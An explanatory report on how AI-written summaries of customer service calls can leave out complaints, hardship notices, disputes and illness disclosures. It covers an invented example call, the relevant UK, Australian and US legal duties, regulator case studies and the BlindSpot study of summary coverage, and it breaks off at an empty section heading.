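# Consequential omissions in AI summaries of customer complaints and hardship signals

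## What is an AI call summary, and which omissions matter?

An AI call summary is a short account of a phone call that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) writes from a recording or transcript. Companies use these summaries in their contact centres, the departments that handle customers' calls, chats and messages. The agent who took a call used to type a note afterwards. Now the model drafts the note, the agent may correct it, and it goes into the customer's file, where colleagues and other software rely on it.

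Large banks already use AI summaries in customer calls. Bacudo (2026), in *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*, reports that more than 18,000 of the bank's service staff use a tool whose functions include summarising why a client is calling. Financial IT's *Barclays Harnesses GenAI to Deliver World-Class Customer Service* (2026) describes summaries at Barclays' US consumer bank that include details such as the reason for the call, the actions taken and the next steps. Organisations also tend to adopt summarisation early. CCMA (2026), a UK contact centre association, found that most organisations at its leadership forum had not yet deployed customer-facing AI at scale and had instead turned to internal tools, including automated call summaries.

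Most of what customers say on a service call requires no action beyond what they called about. A trigger statement is a remark that may create a duty for the company, however the customer words it. For example, a customer may say that they cannot make a payment, that a charge is wrong, that the company let them down or that they are seriously ill. A summary can leave out a trigger statement even when everything in it is accurate.

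### From speech to record

*AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how NatWest, a British bank, summarises calls and meetings between customers and banking advisers. An off-the-shelf speech recognition service transcribes the audio. Software then masks inappropriate content, replaces the names of the customer and adviser, and splits very long transcripts. Every 15 minutes, a language model processes the queued transcripts. The prompt specifies bullet points on six themes, including "actions", "soft facts" about the client's personal situation, and "queries and status", with emphasis on the two most important actions. The adviser reviews the draft, and the summary and transcript go into the bank's customer database. In 2025 the system handled about 12,000 conversations a month for over 300 advisers and saved them an average of 15 minutes per call.

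The bank also sets word limits for summaries. Calls of up to 15 minutes make up 82% of its volume. Their transcripts run to roughly 1,100 words, and their summaries must be 100 to 150 words.

Other designs skip or rearrange some of these steps. The customer-support system in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) runs its model again with each new message or phone call, adding to the notes as the case develops. Some models work directly from the audio, without a transcript. *Beyond Transcripts* (2026) compared one such model with three that read transcripts of 13 conversations.

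The adviser's review is the last point at which somebody who heard the call sees the summary. Gupta and colleagues analysed more than 300 summaries over two weeks and found that advisers had left 89% unchanged and made major corrections to 1%. These figures are less encouraging if advisers were too busy to compare each draft with what they remembered of the call, and edit counts can't show whether they made that comparison.

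After that, most of the summary's readers were not on the call. *View generative AI-powered post-contact summaries in Amazon Connect*, an AWS manual page for Amazon's contact centre software, lists agents finishing their paperwork, managers and supervisors reviewing contacts, and developers who feed the summaries straight into other systems. AWS recommends reviewing the summaries "instead of reading through transcripts and monitoring calls". In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), who all work at the contact centre software company Observe.AI, add the next agent who picks up the case, analysts who look for trends, and auditors. So there may well be a complete, searchable transcript that nobody opens.

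### An invented call

A credit card borrower rings the lender to move the monthly payment date, and the agent moves it. During the call, the borrower mentions in passing that they have been off work with depression, that they can't make the full payment this month or next, that they got a late fee because nobody rang back as promised, and that they did not make one of the card payments on the account. The transcript contains 20 facts, and the table shows which of them appear in each of three possible summaries. The table lists the four trigger statements last, although they were scattered through the call.

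| Fact in the transcript | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The borrower wants to move the payment date | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The date moves from the 3rd to the 24th | yes | yes | wrong: "27th" |
| 3. The new date applies from the next statement | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. The account is a credit card | – | yes | – |
| 5. The borrower passed the security questions | – | yes | – |
| 6. The borrower pays through the lender's app | – | yes | – |
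| 7. The borrower's rent goes out on the 1st | – | yes | – |
| 8. The first billing period after the change will be longer | – | yes | – |
| 9. The next statement will show the minimum payment | – | yes | – |
| 10. The borrower confirmed their postal address | – | yes | – |
| 11. The borrower confirmed their email address | – | yes | – |
| 12. The borrower wants paperless statements | – | yes | – |
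| 13. The lender will confirm the change by text message | – | yes | – |
| 14. The borrower asked whether the app will show the new date | – | yes | – |
| 15. The agent answered that it will, from tomorrow | – | yes | – |
| 16. The borrower declined a satisfaction survey | – | yes | – |
| 17. The borrower has been off work with depression (vulnerability disclosure) | – | – | yes |
| 18. The borrower cannot make the full payment this month or next (hardship notice) | – | – | yes |
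| 19. The borrower got a late fee because nobody rang back as promised (complaint) | – | – | yes |
| 20. The borrower never made one card payment on the account (dispute) | – | – | yes |

Summary A has three correct facts, all about the date change, and reads like a good note of a routine call. Summary B has all 16 facts that are not triggers, and anyone comparing the two would probably prefer it. Summary C has all four triggers and three statements about the date change, one of which is wrong.

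The three summaries rank differently on faithfulness and completeness, two of the usual criteria for judging summaries. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the summary's contents. A and B are wholly faithful, but C isn't, because "27th" is a commission error, something the model added or altered without support in the source. Completeness is the degree to which the summary contains what it should from the source. If every fact counts equally, B is by far the most complete.

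Recall is the share of relevant items that a process catches, so it depends on who decides what is relevant. In NatWest's trial, 22 advisers rated summaries on criteria including "inclusion of all critical information from the conversation", and each adviser had to judge what was critical. Trigger recall is a narrower measure, which is the number of trigger statements a reader can recognise in the summary divided by the number in the source. The miss rate is one minus trigger recall. Summary C keeps all four trigger statements. Summaries A and B keep none, so their miss rate is 100%.

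A check on AI summaries can fail by passing a bad summary or by raising a false alarm, which means flagging a sound one. If a check flags 5 out of 100 sound summaries, its false alarm rate is 5%. The checker is often an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to assess the first one's output, for instance by scoring it from 1 to 5.

Hand-typed notes were not necessarily better. In the customer-support system that adds to its notes as the case proceeds, the model's notes scored 0.871 for completeness and the agents' own notes scored 0.624. But that score covers information in general, and notes that include more overall may still omit every trigger, as summary B does.

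### The test

A consequential omission occurs when a summary leaves out a trigger statement, so that someone who reads only the summary would not take the action the call required.

Let *R*(call) be the list of actions that the call requires of the company, and *R*(summary) the list of actions that a trained member of staff would take from the summary alone. An omission is consequential if an action is in *R*(call) but not in *R*(summary), and restoring the missing statement would add that action to *R*(summary). For the invented call, *R*(call) contains the date change, some response to the borrower's inability to pay, the handling of a complaint about the fee, an inquiry into the card payment, and a conversation about what support the borrower needs. A colleague who read only summary A or B would see that the date had already been changed and do nothing. Restoring fact 18 would prompt the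 colleague to respond to the hardship, whereas restoring fact 16 would only show that the borrower didn't want a survey.

The test applies to each action separately because different details can trigger the same action. Suppose a summary includes the borrower's inability to pay but omits their depression. A colleague would probably still refer the borrower to the team that handles financial difficulty, but would not know to ask whether the borrower currently finds phone calls hard. The omission is therefore consequential for asking that question, but not for the referral.

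A case that didn't involve AI clearly shows the harm a lost trigger can do. In its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, asks firms to keep systems for noting and retrieving a customer's needs. It also describes a failure at a debt management firm. A customer wrote to the firm to say that they had cancer, had given up work and were struggling, and enclosed new figures for income and spending. A member of staff received the letter and did nothing. The firm went on collecting payments that the customer couldn't afford for six months, until the matter came up in an annual review. A summary that omits the same news is likely to have the same effect on the customer if the next reader has no reason to look further.

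Summary C's wrong date is an error rather than an omission, but it could still lead to another late fee if a colleague repeated "the 27th" to the borrower. Staff have a good chance of catching the mistake because the billing system holds the correct date, whereas the borrower's depression may not be recorded anywhere else.

### What the test leaves out

A summary is meant to leave things out. Across 20 language models and 2,500 real calls, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that transcripts were on average about 24 times as long as their summaries, with individual models ranging from about 11 to 41. Summary A drops 13 facts that are not triggers. Omitting the survey or the paperless statements, for example, does not deprive the borrower of anything the call obliged the lender to do. These omissions are harmless, and a measure that penalises them will push the model towards summary B.

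A trigger can also be lost before the language model receives the transcript. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) lists upstream data bottlenecks among the practical problems of summarising dialogue, and NatWest's own example of a poor transcript has missing words. If speech recognition drops "never" from "I never made that payment", the transcript shows the customer confirming the payment, and a faithful summary will repeat the error. The borrower suffers the same loss whether the error arises in the transcript or the summary, but a transcript error has to be fixed at the transcription stage. Somebody has to check the audio to find it, because the summary will match the transcript.

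Some calls get no summary at all. Gupta and colleagues found that short conversations produced worse summaries with more invented content, so the bank excluded transcripts of fewer than 50 words and calls of under three minutes because these typically lacked significant information. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but a customer can disclose hardship in eleven words: "I've lost my job and I can't pay you this month." Mayilvaghanan and colleagues similarly note that short turns within a call, such as "I don't consent", often carry legally binding intent. A missing summary is at least visible, and AWS's software displays an error message with the reason.

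Some triggers survive in a weakened form. One summary says "Customer mentioned work situation" where it should mention the depression. The subject is still there, but the wording is too weak for anyone to act on. Trigger recall counts only what a reader can recognise, so this trigger counts as missed. It is worth recording separately, because a search for absent topics would not flag it. Not every softening does this damage. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues warn against summaries that turn strong frustration into mild "dissatisfaction", since that hides the risk of losing the customer. But "dissatisfaction" is about as useful a word as a summary could contain for spotting a complaint, whereas "Customer asked about a fee" would hide the complaint.

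Position within the summary matters too. NatWest's published sample has a customer expressing "frustration and disbelief" at a property valuation, and further down it notes that the customer's husband has cancer. The action list underneath has two entries, a higher credit card limit and a referral of the valuation issue to the mortgage team. It has no step for logging a complaint or offering support. Somebody who reads the whole sample could still act on both remarks, so by the test nothing consequential is missing, but somebody who works from the action list would not act on them.

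### Hard cases

Suppose the agent refunds the late fee on the spot and the borrower says "thanks, that's fine". A model that summarises outcomes will write "late fee refunded", but a UK firm still has duties to meet. The FCA's *DISP 1.5 Complaints resolved by close of the third business day* exempts a firm that settles a complaint this quickly from some of the rules on time limits and forwarding, and the customer's acceptance need not be in writing. The firm must still promptly send a "summary resolution communication", a duty that the Financial Ombudsman Service's *How to settle complaints* repeats. Under the FCA's *DISP 1.9 Complaints record rule*, the firm must also keep a record of each complaint and of what it did about it, for three years in most cases. The omission matters because a colleague who reads only "late fee refunded" would not know there had been a complaint, and so would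 neither send the letter nor make the record.

Firms can fail to record complaints even without AI. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, spent part of 2025 looking into possible under-reporting of complaints by financial advice firms, according to its *Financial advice update February 2026* (2026). AdviserVoice's *Think your clients aren’t complaining?* (2026) gives the regulator's position that firms must capture a complaint however minor it is and however quickly it is resolved. The customer doesn't have to use the word "complaint" under the Australian rules, according to Mondaq, a site that carries legal commentary. Hall & Wilcox's *ASIC’s IDR dashboard*, a law firm's reading of the 2025 complaints data, reports that a significant proportion of complaints ended within one day.

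"Late fee refunded" could be enough in two cases. The agent may have already logged the complaint and sent the letter, leaving the reader nothing to do. Or the borrower may have asked about the fee without complaining, and the agent waived it as a courtesy. But the reader can't tell from those three words which kind of call took place.

A hint of illness is harder to handle. Suppose the borrower never mentions depression and says only "I've started new tablets and I keep losing track of things". The FCA lists mention of medication among the signs that staff could look out for. It says that when a customer briefly mentions something that could indicate vulnerability, staff should follow it up, for example by asking sensitively whether it might affect their needs. It doesn't expect them to look beyond clear indicators or to press a customer who plainly doesn't want to say more. If the agent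 asked and the borrower said that all was well, the summary can probably leave out the tablets. If the agent didn't ask, the summary should record the hint without interpreting it, for example as "mentioned new medication, agent did not ask further". Writing "customer has memory problems" would avoid the omission but introduce a commission error.

How much weight to give hints is partly a matter of judgement. Firms must meet the principles behind the guidance but are not bound to follow each action in it, so "required" applies less strictly here than it does to the refunded fee. Still, hints may be all that a firm gets. Lees, a researcher at the charity Money and Mental Health, cites research for the FCA in which only 42% of customers in vulnerable circumstances had disclosed them to their provider. A remark like "it's been a long week" surely fails the test, but careful people will sometimes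 disagree about remarks that fall between that and the tablets. Some signs on the FCA's list, such as shortness of breath, never reach a transcript.

Finally, a company may leave out health details on purpose. UK data protection law limits what it may record to what is necessary. The FCA tells firms to record only enough to understand a customer's needs and act on them, while weighing the harm that could follow if they record nothing. It allows them to record the support the customer asked for instead of the condition, though the note still counts as sensitive health data if a reader could infer the condition from it. The test works well here because it depends on the actions a summary preserves, not its wording. "Customer off work for health reasons, cannot pay in full this month or next, ask what support they need" omits the diagnosis but preserves all the actions. Shortening it to "Customer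 cannot pay in full this month or next" removes the instruction to ask about support, which matters even if the motive for the deletion was good.

Automatic redaction removes information by type, regardless of the summary's purpose. AWS warns that even if a company chooses to hide only certain kinds of personal data, the software replaces all the personal data it identifies in the call summary with a tag. Whether that matters depends on what the tag replaced. Unlike summary A, a summary with a tag at least gives the reader a reason to open the transcript.

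## When do a customer's words create a legal duty?

A remark on the phone can create the same duty as a letter. Customers in the UK and Australia can complain by phone, and Australian borrowers can also give a hardship notice by phone. In the US, a customer can report a wrong debit card payment by phone, but has to write to the lender to get full protection for a credit card billing dispute.

None of the rules in the table requires the customer to use a set phrase. The deadlines generally run from the day the company receives the customer's statement, whether or not anyone there recognises it, so leaving the statement out of a summary does not extend them.

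| Trigger | Is speech enough? | What the customer must convey | What the company must do, and when | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: complaint | Yes | Dissatisfaction, plus financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience | Respond in writing within 8 weeks, or 15 business days for payment complaints | The customer can go to the ombudsman and may be able to sue |
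| UK: vulnerability disclosure | Yes | A circumstance that raises the risk of harm | Respond to the customer's needs; no fixed deadline | The regulator can act on poor treatment |
| Australia: hardship notice | Yes | That they cannot or will not be able to pay | Give a decision within 21 days, or later if the lender asks for information | Civil penalty |
| Australia: complaint | Yes | Dissatisfaction, where they expect a response | Respond in writing, usually within 30 calendar days | The customer can go to the ombudsman; the regulator can sue |
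| US, Regulation E: error in an electronic transfer from a bank account | Yes, but the bank may ask for written confirmation | Who they are and why they think there is an error | Investigate within 10 business days, or longer if the bank provisionally refunds the money | Damages |
| US, Regulation Z: credit card billing error | No | The same, in writing | Acknowledge within 30 days and resolve within two billing cycles, at most 90 days | Damages, and loss of the right to collect up to $50 |
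| US, Regulation X: mortgage servicing error | No | The same, in writing | Acknowledge within 5 business days and usually respond within 30 | Damages |
| US, Fair Debt Collection Practices Act: disputed debt | No | That they dispute the debt, in writing, within 30 days of the collector's notice | Stop collecting until the collector has sent verification | Damages |

### Complaints in the UK

The FCA's handbook glossary defines a complaint as any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, "whether justified or not". The customer must also allege harm, either harm that has already happened or harm they "may suffer" in future. The harm can be a financial loss, or distress or inconvenience that is material. The definition doesn't require the financial loss to be material, so on its wording even a small fee is enough. For most of the complaint-handling rules, the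 matter must also fall within the remit of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

The FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules*, last updated in June 2026, require firms to acknowledge a complaint promptly in writing. Within eight weeks, the firm must send a final response that accepts the complaint, offers redress or rejects the complaint with reasons. If it can't, it must explain the delay and tell the customer that they may now go to the ombudsman. For complaints about payment services and electronic money, the limit is 15 business days, which the firm can extend to 35 in exceptional circumstances.

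It isn't always obvious whether a remark meets the definition. In *Davis v Lloyds Bank plc* (2021), a Court of Appeal case, a property owner named Clive Davis had bought two interest rate swaps from the bank to protect against rising rates. After the regulator found poor practice in sales of such products, Lloyds agreed to review past sales and invited Davis to take part. He replied by email that he would certainly have been better off without the swaps. He added that a different product would have suited him better and that he would like to know why the bank had never offered it.

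Davis later argued that this email, alone or together with later ones, was a complaint, and that the bank therefore owed him the duties in the FCA's complaint rules. The court disagreed. Lord Justice Lewison divided the definition of a complaint into three requirements: an expression of dissatisfaction, a financial service it concerns, and an allegation of loss, distress or inconvenience. The test is how a reasonable recipient would understand the words in context. Here the bank had asked for information for a review that Davis could join without complaining.

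Lewison did not accept that "better off without it" expressed dissatisfaction. A homeowner whose house doesn't burn down would have been better off without fire insurance, but may be happy with the policy. Davis had not alleged a loss either, because his email proposed to work out how much he had lost, "if at all". The words "may suffer" in the definition didn't help him, since they refer to future loss, not to doubt about whether he had already suffered a loss. He had to allege a loss, though he didn't need to prove it or put a figure on it.

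The court accepted that a complaint can extend over several messages, but a customer can't build one afterwards from a "mosaic" of remarks taken out of context. Deadlines depend on the date of the complaint, so people must be able to identify that date without sifting through a mass of old material.

This is a problem for summaries, which take remarks out of context. Suppose a summary of the invented call lists "late fee charged last month" and "customer was expecting a callback" in separate bullets. It includes both facts but omits the borrower's complaint, which was that the missing callback caused the fee. A summary needs to include the causal link the borrower made.

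Labels can also mislead. "Customer complained about swap" would have been wrong for Davis's email, and "customer has no complaint" would have discouraged anyone from looking further. A trained reader could do more with "says he would have been better off without the swaps and asks why the bank did not offer an alternative". Lloyds did log one of his later emails as a complaint, but that one concerned which swaps the review covered, not the original sale. Recording a complaint is of limited use unless the file also includes what it is about.

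Firms shouldn't take too much comfort from *Davis* when a customer's remark is ambiguous, because Davis was responding to the bank's invitation to supply information. A borrower who volunteers, during a call about something else, that the lender's mistake cost them money is in a much stronger position than Davis was.

On the consequences of a missed complaint, Lewison noted that a private person can in principle sue a firm for breaking the FCA's rules. However, Chowdhury and Mallon (2024), in *Harrop v Skipton Building Society and Self v Santander Cards UK Limited*, report that the Court of Appeal later ruled that the complaint rules do not create an enforceable obligation to pay redress.

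The ombudsman's time limits may matter more to most customers. According to a Mondaq commentary on *Davis*, making a complaint stops the clock on the six-year and three-year limits for taking a case to the ombudsman, but the customer needs a written acknowledgement or some other record that the firm received the complaint. A firm that overlooks a complaint won't send an acknowledgement, though the call recording might count as a record if the firm still has it.

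### Illness and payment difficulty in the UK

In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The regulator's guidance on vulnerable customers describes how they can do so. Telling a lender about an illness does not start a deadline, but the disclosure counts in whatever form it comes. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 also requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Depression can qualify as a disability if its effects are substantial and long-term.

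In the UK, the FCA's consumer credit rules require lenders to treat borrowers in or approaching arrears with forbearance, for example by accepting reduced payments for a while. The UK has no direct equivalent of the Australian hardship notice, and the forbearance duty has no 21-day limit that a supervisor could use to find overdue cases.

### Hardship notices and complaints in Australia

Section 72 of the National Credit Code, part of Australia's *National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2009), lets borrowers give a hardship notice by telling the lender, "orally or in writing", that they consider they are or will be unable to meet their obligations. The Parliament of Australia's account of the bill behind the section adds that borrowers don't have to give reasons. *New financial hardship application and enforcement processes*, a guide by the law firm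 Bright Law, concludes that lenders must therefore train call centre staff to recognise an oral request.

In the October 2024 compilation of the Act, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The lender has 21 days from receiving the notice to give its decision or to ask for relevant information.
2. If it asks, the borrower has 21 days to reply.
3. The lender must then decide within 21 days of receiving the information. If none arrives, it has 28 days from the date of its request.

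The lender may refuse to change the contract, but must then give its reasons and the details of the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), the country's financial ombudsman. A lender that fails to give the required notice of its decision can face a civil penalty of 5,000 penalty units, the unit in which Australian law sets fines. No notice is required if the lender and customer agree to defer or reduce payments for 90 days or less. According to Bright Law, the lender must also deal with an outstanding hardship application before it starts enforcement, with limited exceptions.

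Borrowers needn't give reasons, but the reasons they give can affect the decision. According to a note to section 72, a lender may refuse if it doesn't believe the difficulty has a reasonable cause, such as illness or unemployment. A summary that omits the borrower's depression therefore withholds the best evidence in the borrower's favour from the colleague who decides on the notice.

The Australian definition of a complaint differs from the British one. ASIC's *Regulatory Guide 271* (2020) covers dissatisfaction about an organisation's products, services, staff or complaint handling where the customer explicitly or implicitly expects a response, or the law requires one. The customer doesn't have to allege a loss. An expectation is implicit if the way the customer raises the matter implies that they reasonably expect the firm to respond or act. Survey comments don't count, nor do reports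 made only to inform the firm, such as news of a broken cash machine. Davis might have done better under this definition because he explicitly asked for an answer, but he would still have had to show he was dissatisfied.

ASIC also tells firms not to reclassify a complaint as "feedback" or an "inquiry" merely because the customer made it orally, the firm thinks it has no merit, or the firm made a goodwill payment. A summary that records a complaint only as "asked about a fee" accidentally reclassifies it as an inquiry. The firm's duty starts when the customer expresses the complaint, even if no one has referred it to a complaints team.

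An ASIC instrument (2020) gives these rules legal force and adopts the guide's definition. The amendments in ASIC's *Summary of changes to RG 271* (2021) mostly clarify how the guide fits with other laws. AdviserVoice was still presenting the same definition to financial advisers in September 2026.

Whether a firm must send a customer a formal written response can depend on its records. Ashurst's *Cause for Complaint?*, a law firm's commentary, covers *ASIC v Telstra Super* (2026), the first contested court case on compliance with these procedures. Firms can usually skip the formal response if they close a complaint to the customer's satisfaction within five business days. Telstra Super, a pension fund, relied on this exception for 18 complaints it had not marked as closed at the time. The judge rejected the argument because a firm can't decide in hindsight that it had closed a complaint.

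The ruling is relevant when an agent refunds a late fee during the call. If nobody noticed that the customer was complaining, the firm would probably struggle to argue that it had closed a complaint and so could use the exception, even though the customer was happy when the call ended.

The same judge found several breaches of the complaints procedure, but held that they did not amount to a breach of the fund's broader duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. One lost complaint is therefore weak evidence that a firm's whole system is unlawful.

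### Six notices in six months

People failed to recognise hardship notices well before AI took notes for them. For *Hardship, hard to get help* (REP 783, 2024), which summarises the fuller REP 782, ASIC examined 10 large home lenders, including their policies and 80 case studies, and met more than 170 staff. The summary's longest case study follows a casual worker, whom ASIC calls Sumit, who had held his home loan for over 18 years when he began to fall behind.

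- **January:** Sumit told the collections team that floods had kept him from working and asked to skip a payment. The agent warned him that this would affect his credit score, so he said he could borrow the money instead.
- **February:** He had been unwell, had missed a week's work and wanted to put the mortgage on hold. The agent tried to transfer him to a colleague, who was unavailable, and the call ended there.
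- **March:** His roof needed repairs. The agent paused the direct debit for a week and asked him to ring back.
- **May:** He had been ill again and said he couldn't catch up for at least three or four weeks. The agent saw that he might need hardship assistance but transferred him to another collections team, which arranged a "promise to pay".
- **June:** He was caring for his mother and asked about paying only interest for a month or two. The agent considered the hardship team but sent him to a branch, and the branch told him to phone.
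- **Later that day:** He rang again and finally reached the hardship team, which approved a three-month arrangement. He had explained his circumstances four times that day.

ASIC counts each of these contacts as a hardship notice, but the lender identified and referred only the last. In the words ASIC quotes, Sumit talks about being unwell, not getting paid and needing some help with his home loan, but he never says "hardship".

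AI summaries of these calls could be accurate but useless. January's might read "Customer asked to skip a payment, was advised of the credit score impact and decided not to proceed". March's might read "Direct debit paused for one week". Both describe a request and its outcome, but neither shows that the lender has anything left to do. The March pause may have fallen within the exception for short deferrals, in which case the lender did not have to give formal notice of its decision, but pausing the payment did not establish whether Sumit could afford his mortgage.

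The failures in May and June were different. The agents partly recognised the problem but sent Sumit to the wrong place. A better summary would not have corrected the transfer during the call, but it could have helped afterwards if a colleague had read "unable to catch up for at least three or four weeks" and passed the case to the hardship team.

As a human baseline, Sumit's case shows that trained staff can repeatedly miss the same borrower's notices. ASIC chose the case as an illustration, and REP 783 gives no overall miss rate, so the case doesn't establish how often staff miss notices in general or whether an AI summary is better or worse than an agent.

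The causes ASIC found included some policies and training materials that wrongly described hardship as short-term or as the result of a specific life event, and some collections staff who concentrated on getting the arrears paid. A company that bases its summarisation prompt on the same training materials could carry the same mistake into the prompt. A model instructed to flag "hardship following a life event" might well fail to flag a borrower who has simply taken on too much debt, the most common reason for home loan hardship notices in ASIC's data.

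The follow-up, ASIC's *Hardship, not as hard to get help* (REP 815, 2025), reports that the ten lenders identified 58% more home loan hardship notices in the 18 months to June 2025 than in the previous 18 months. Lenders had corrected their training materials and taught staff to identify hardship. ASIC thinks some of them have become better at it, but attributes part of the rise to the cost of living. We can't work out from this increase how many notices lenders used to miss, because nobody knows how many borrowers tried to give one in either period. At least one lender was still reviewing how it identifies and records notices.

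ASIC also found that progress was uneven, and consumer groups told it that some lenders still gave borrowers standard responses that ignored their circumstances. In August 2025, a court ordered National Australia Bank to pay a A$15.5 million penalty for failing to respond to customers facing hardship.

### When a phone call is not enough

In the US, whether a spoken dispute has full legal effect can depend on the type of account. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments, and requires the bank to investigate an oral report. The bank may ask the customer to confirm the report in writing within 10 business days, but can't wait for the confirmation before starting its investigation. If the confirmation never arrives, the bank can take longer to investigate without provisionally refunding the money.

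Regulation Z covers credit cards. To use its billing-error procedure, the customer must write to the address the lender gives for this purpose (a phone call is not enough), and the notice must arrive within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. The customer may then withhold the disputed amount while the lender investigates, and the lender may not try to collect it or report it as overdue.

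A phone call about a credit card can still have legal effect. If someone else used the card, the cardholder is liable for at most $50, and isn't liable for any unauthorised use after notifying the lender, which they can do by phone. A borrower who calls to say "I never made that payment" has therefore given notice that protects them from liability for later unauthorised use, but hasn't opened a billing-error dispute.

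Regulation X, which applies to companies that administer mortgages, and the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which applies mainly to outside debt collectors, also reserve their strongest protections for people who write to the company. But a collector can't safely ignore a spoken dispute. If a collector knows that a consumer disputes a debt and reports the debt to a credit bureau, it must report the dispute too, and the Act does not limit this duty to written disputes.

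US summaries therefore also need to record whether the agent told the customer to put the complaint in writing. Suppose a customer disputes a credit card charge by phone, hears "I've made a note of that" and assumes the lender is handling it. The lender may not have missed any billing-error deadline, because none has started. But the customer's 60 days to dispute the charge in writing are running out, and a colleague who sees the dispute in the summary could still warn them in time.

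The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) warned that a chatbot may fail to recognise that a consumer is invoking their federal rights. Some chatbots, and some human agents working from rigid scripts, responded only to specific words or syntax. One customer complained that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute and provide a credit within 48 hours. The credit had not arrived the following week, and another agent confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute.

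Much of the industry then used chatbots that followed fixed rules or matched keywords. Today's language models are far better at recognizing a dispute described in unfamiliar words, so that part of the warning applies less now. Summaries carry a slightly different risk, because a model can interpret a remark correctly and still leave it out.

The warning never had the force of law. The CFPB said at the time that the warning imposed no obligations and did not interpret any regulation, and its website now marks the accompanying press release as archived and possibly outdated. The underlying duties come from the statutes and regulations on disputes, so neither fact affects them.

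### The four remarks in the invented call

The borrower's statement that they can't make the full payment this month or next is a clear hardship notice under Australian law. If the call took place on 1 June, the lender would have until 22 June to give its decision, unless it asked for more information or agreed to short-term relief. The lender seems to have only a weak argument that it already deferred the payment by moving the date from the 3rd to the 24th, because the borrower's problem is the amount as well as the date. In the UK, the lender should respond with forbearance, but there is no fixed deadline. US federal law has no equivalent notice for credit card borrowers.

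The borrower's remark about the late fee meets all three requirements from *Davis*. The borrower is dissatisfied, the missed callback was part of the lender's service, and the fee is a financial loss. The UK lender would normally have eight weeks to respond, or could use the simpler procedure for complaints it settles within three business days. In Australia, a borrower who blames the lender for a charge probably expects somebody to look into it, even if the lender might say that a remark made in passing doesn't call for a response. ASIC also wants firms to identify complaints proactively.

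The card payment is harder to classify. "I never made that payment" suggests that a stranger used the card and doesn't necessarily criticise the lender, so it may not yet be a complaint in the UK. It could become one if the lender mishandles the report. The lender has to look into the payment either way, because the rules on unauthorised transactions don't depend on whether the borrower is unhappy with its service. In the US, the borrower should also write to the lender to secure their billing-error rights, although with a debit card the call alone would have been enough to start the bank's investigation. Omitting the account type, one of the 20 facts in the table, is usually harmless because the lender's own system records it, but a reader without access to that system would need it in the summary.

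The borrower's depression creates the least precise duty. In Australia it supports the hardship notice, and in the UK it should lead the lender to ask what help the borrower needs. Neither country sets a deadline for that conversation. A list of overdue cases might eventually reveal a complaint or hardship notice that someone logged and then forgot, but it would never show an illness that triggers no deadline.

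## How often do AI summaries leave out what matters, and why?

There seems to be no published figure for how often AI summaries omit complaints, disputes or hardship notices. Calculating one would mean marking every such statement in a large set of real calls, and companies have good reasons not to share recordings of customers talking about debt and illness. The closest study used real customer calls but measured other things. Other studies have found that omissions are common in summaries of chats and meetings, and in the notes that AI writes for doctors. This evidence is indirect, and none of it gives a miss rate that a lender could apply to its own calls.

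### What BlindSpot measures

In the closest study, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had 20 models summarise 2,500 real calls from 12 industries. The calls averaged about 37 minutes, much longer than most of NatWest's. The prompts, such as "Summarize the following dialog", didn't ask for any particular kind of information.

The researchers compared each summary with its transcript using a method they call BlindSpot. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labels most features of each turn (one person's uninterrupted speech), and simple code adds the rest, such as the turn's position in the call. The labels cover 15 dimensions, such as topic, where each turn gets one of 22 labels, including "billing", "scheduling" and "complaint". A model then splits the summary into single claims, which get labels too. A trained annotator checked 1,000 pairs of turns and claims and agreed with about 94% of the labels.

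BlindSpot calculates up to two scores for each dimension. Coverage is the share of the transcript's labels that also appear in the summary:

Coverage = (number of labels in both the transcript and the summary) ÷ (number of labels in the transcript)

The Fidelity Gap measures how far the proportions differ:

Fidelity Gap = ½ × Σ |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|

*P*(*c*) is the share of the transcript's turns that have label *c*, *Q*(*c*) is the share of the summary's claims that have it, and Σ sums the differences across all labels. The gap is 0 when the proportions match.

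Suppose 60% of the turns in a call are about billing, 30% are about scheduling and 10% are a complaint. In the summary, half the claims are about billing and half are about scheduling. Two of the three labels appear in the summary, so Coverage is 67%. The Fidelity Gap is half the sum of the differences in each label's share, or half of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1, which is 0.2.

The table gives the averages for all 20 models.

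| Dimension | What the labels record | Coverage | Fidelity Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Agent or customer | 98% | 0.15 |
| Position | Which fifth of the call | 98% | 0.16 |
| Politeness | From impolite to very polite | 95% | 0.22 |
| Urgency | From none to critical | 93% | 0.14 |
| Turn length | From very short to very long | 87% | 0.12 |
| Solution | Kinds of fix, advice or follow-up | 85% | 0.15 |
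| Language complexity | Plain, technical, blunt and so on | 83% | 0.20 |
| Sentiment | From very negative to very positive | 83% | 0.19 |
| Topic | What the turn is about | 77% | 0.24 |
| Disfluency | Hesitations and false starts | 69% | 0.18 |
| Agent action | Asking, informing, escalating and so on | 67% | 0.48 |
| Information repetition | Who repeats whom | 62% | 0.35 |
| Entity type | Kinds of name, date, amount and so on | 54% | 0.39 |
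| Emotion shift | Whether the summary changes the emotion | – | 0.33 |
| Temporal sequence | Whether events stay in order | – | 0.73 |

Average Coverage across the dimensions was 81%, and most models scored between 80% and 82%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are considerably more capable and may do better, but summarizing still requires choosing what to leave out. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same calls because the data belong to Observe.AI, the researchers' employer, which can't release the transcripts.

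### What the scores can hide

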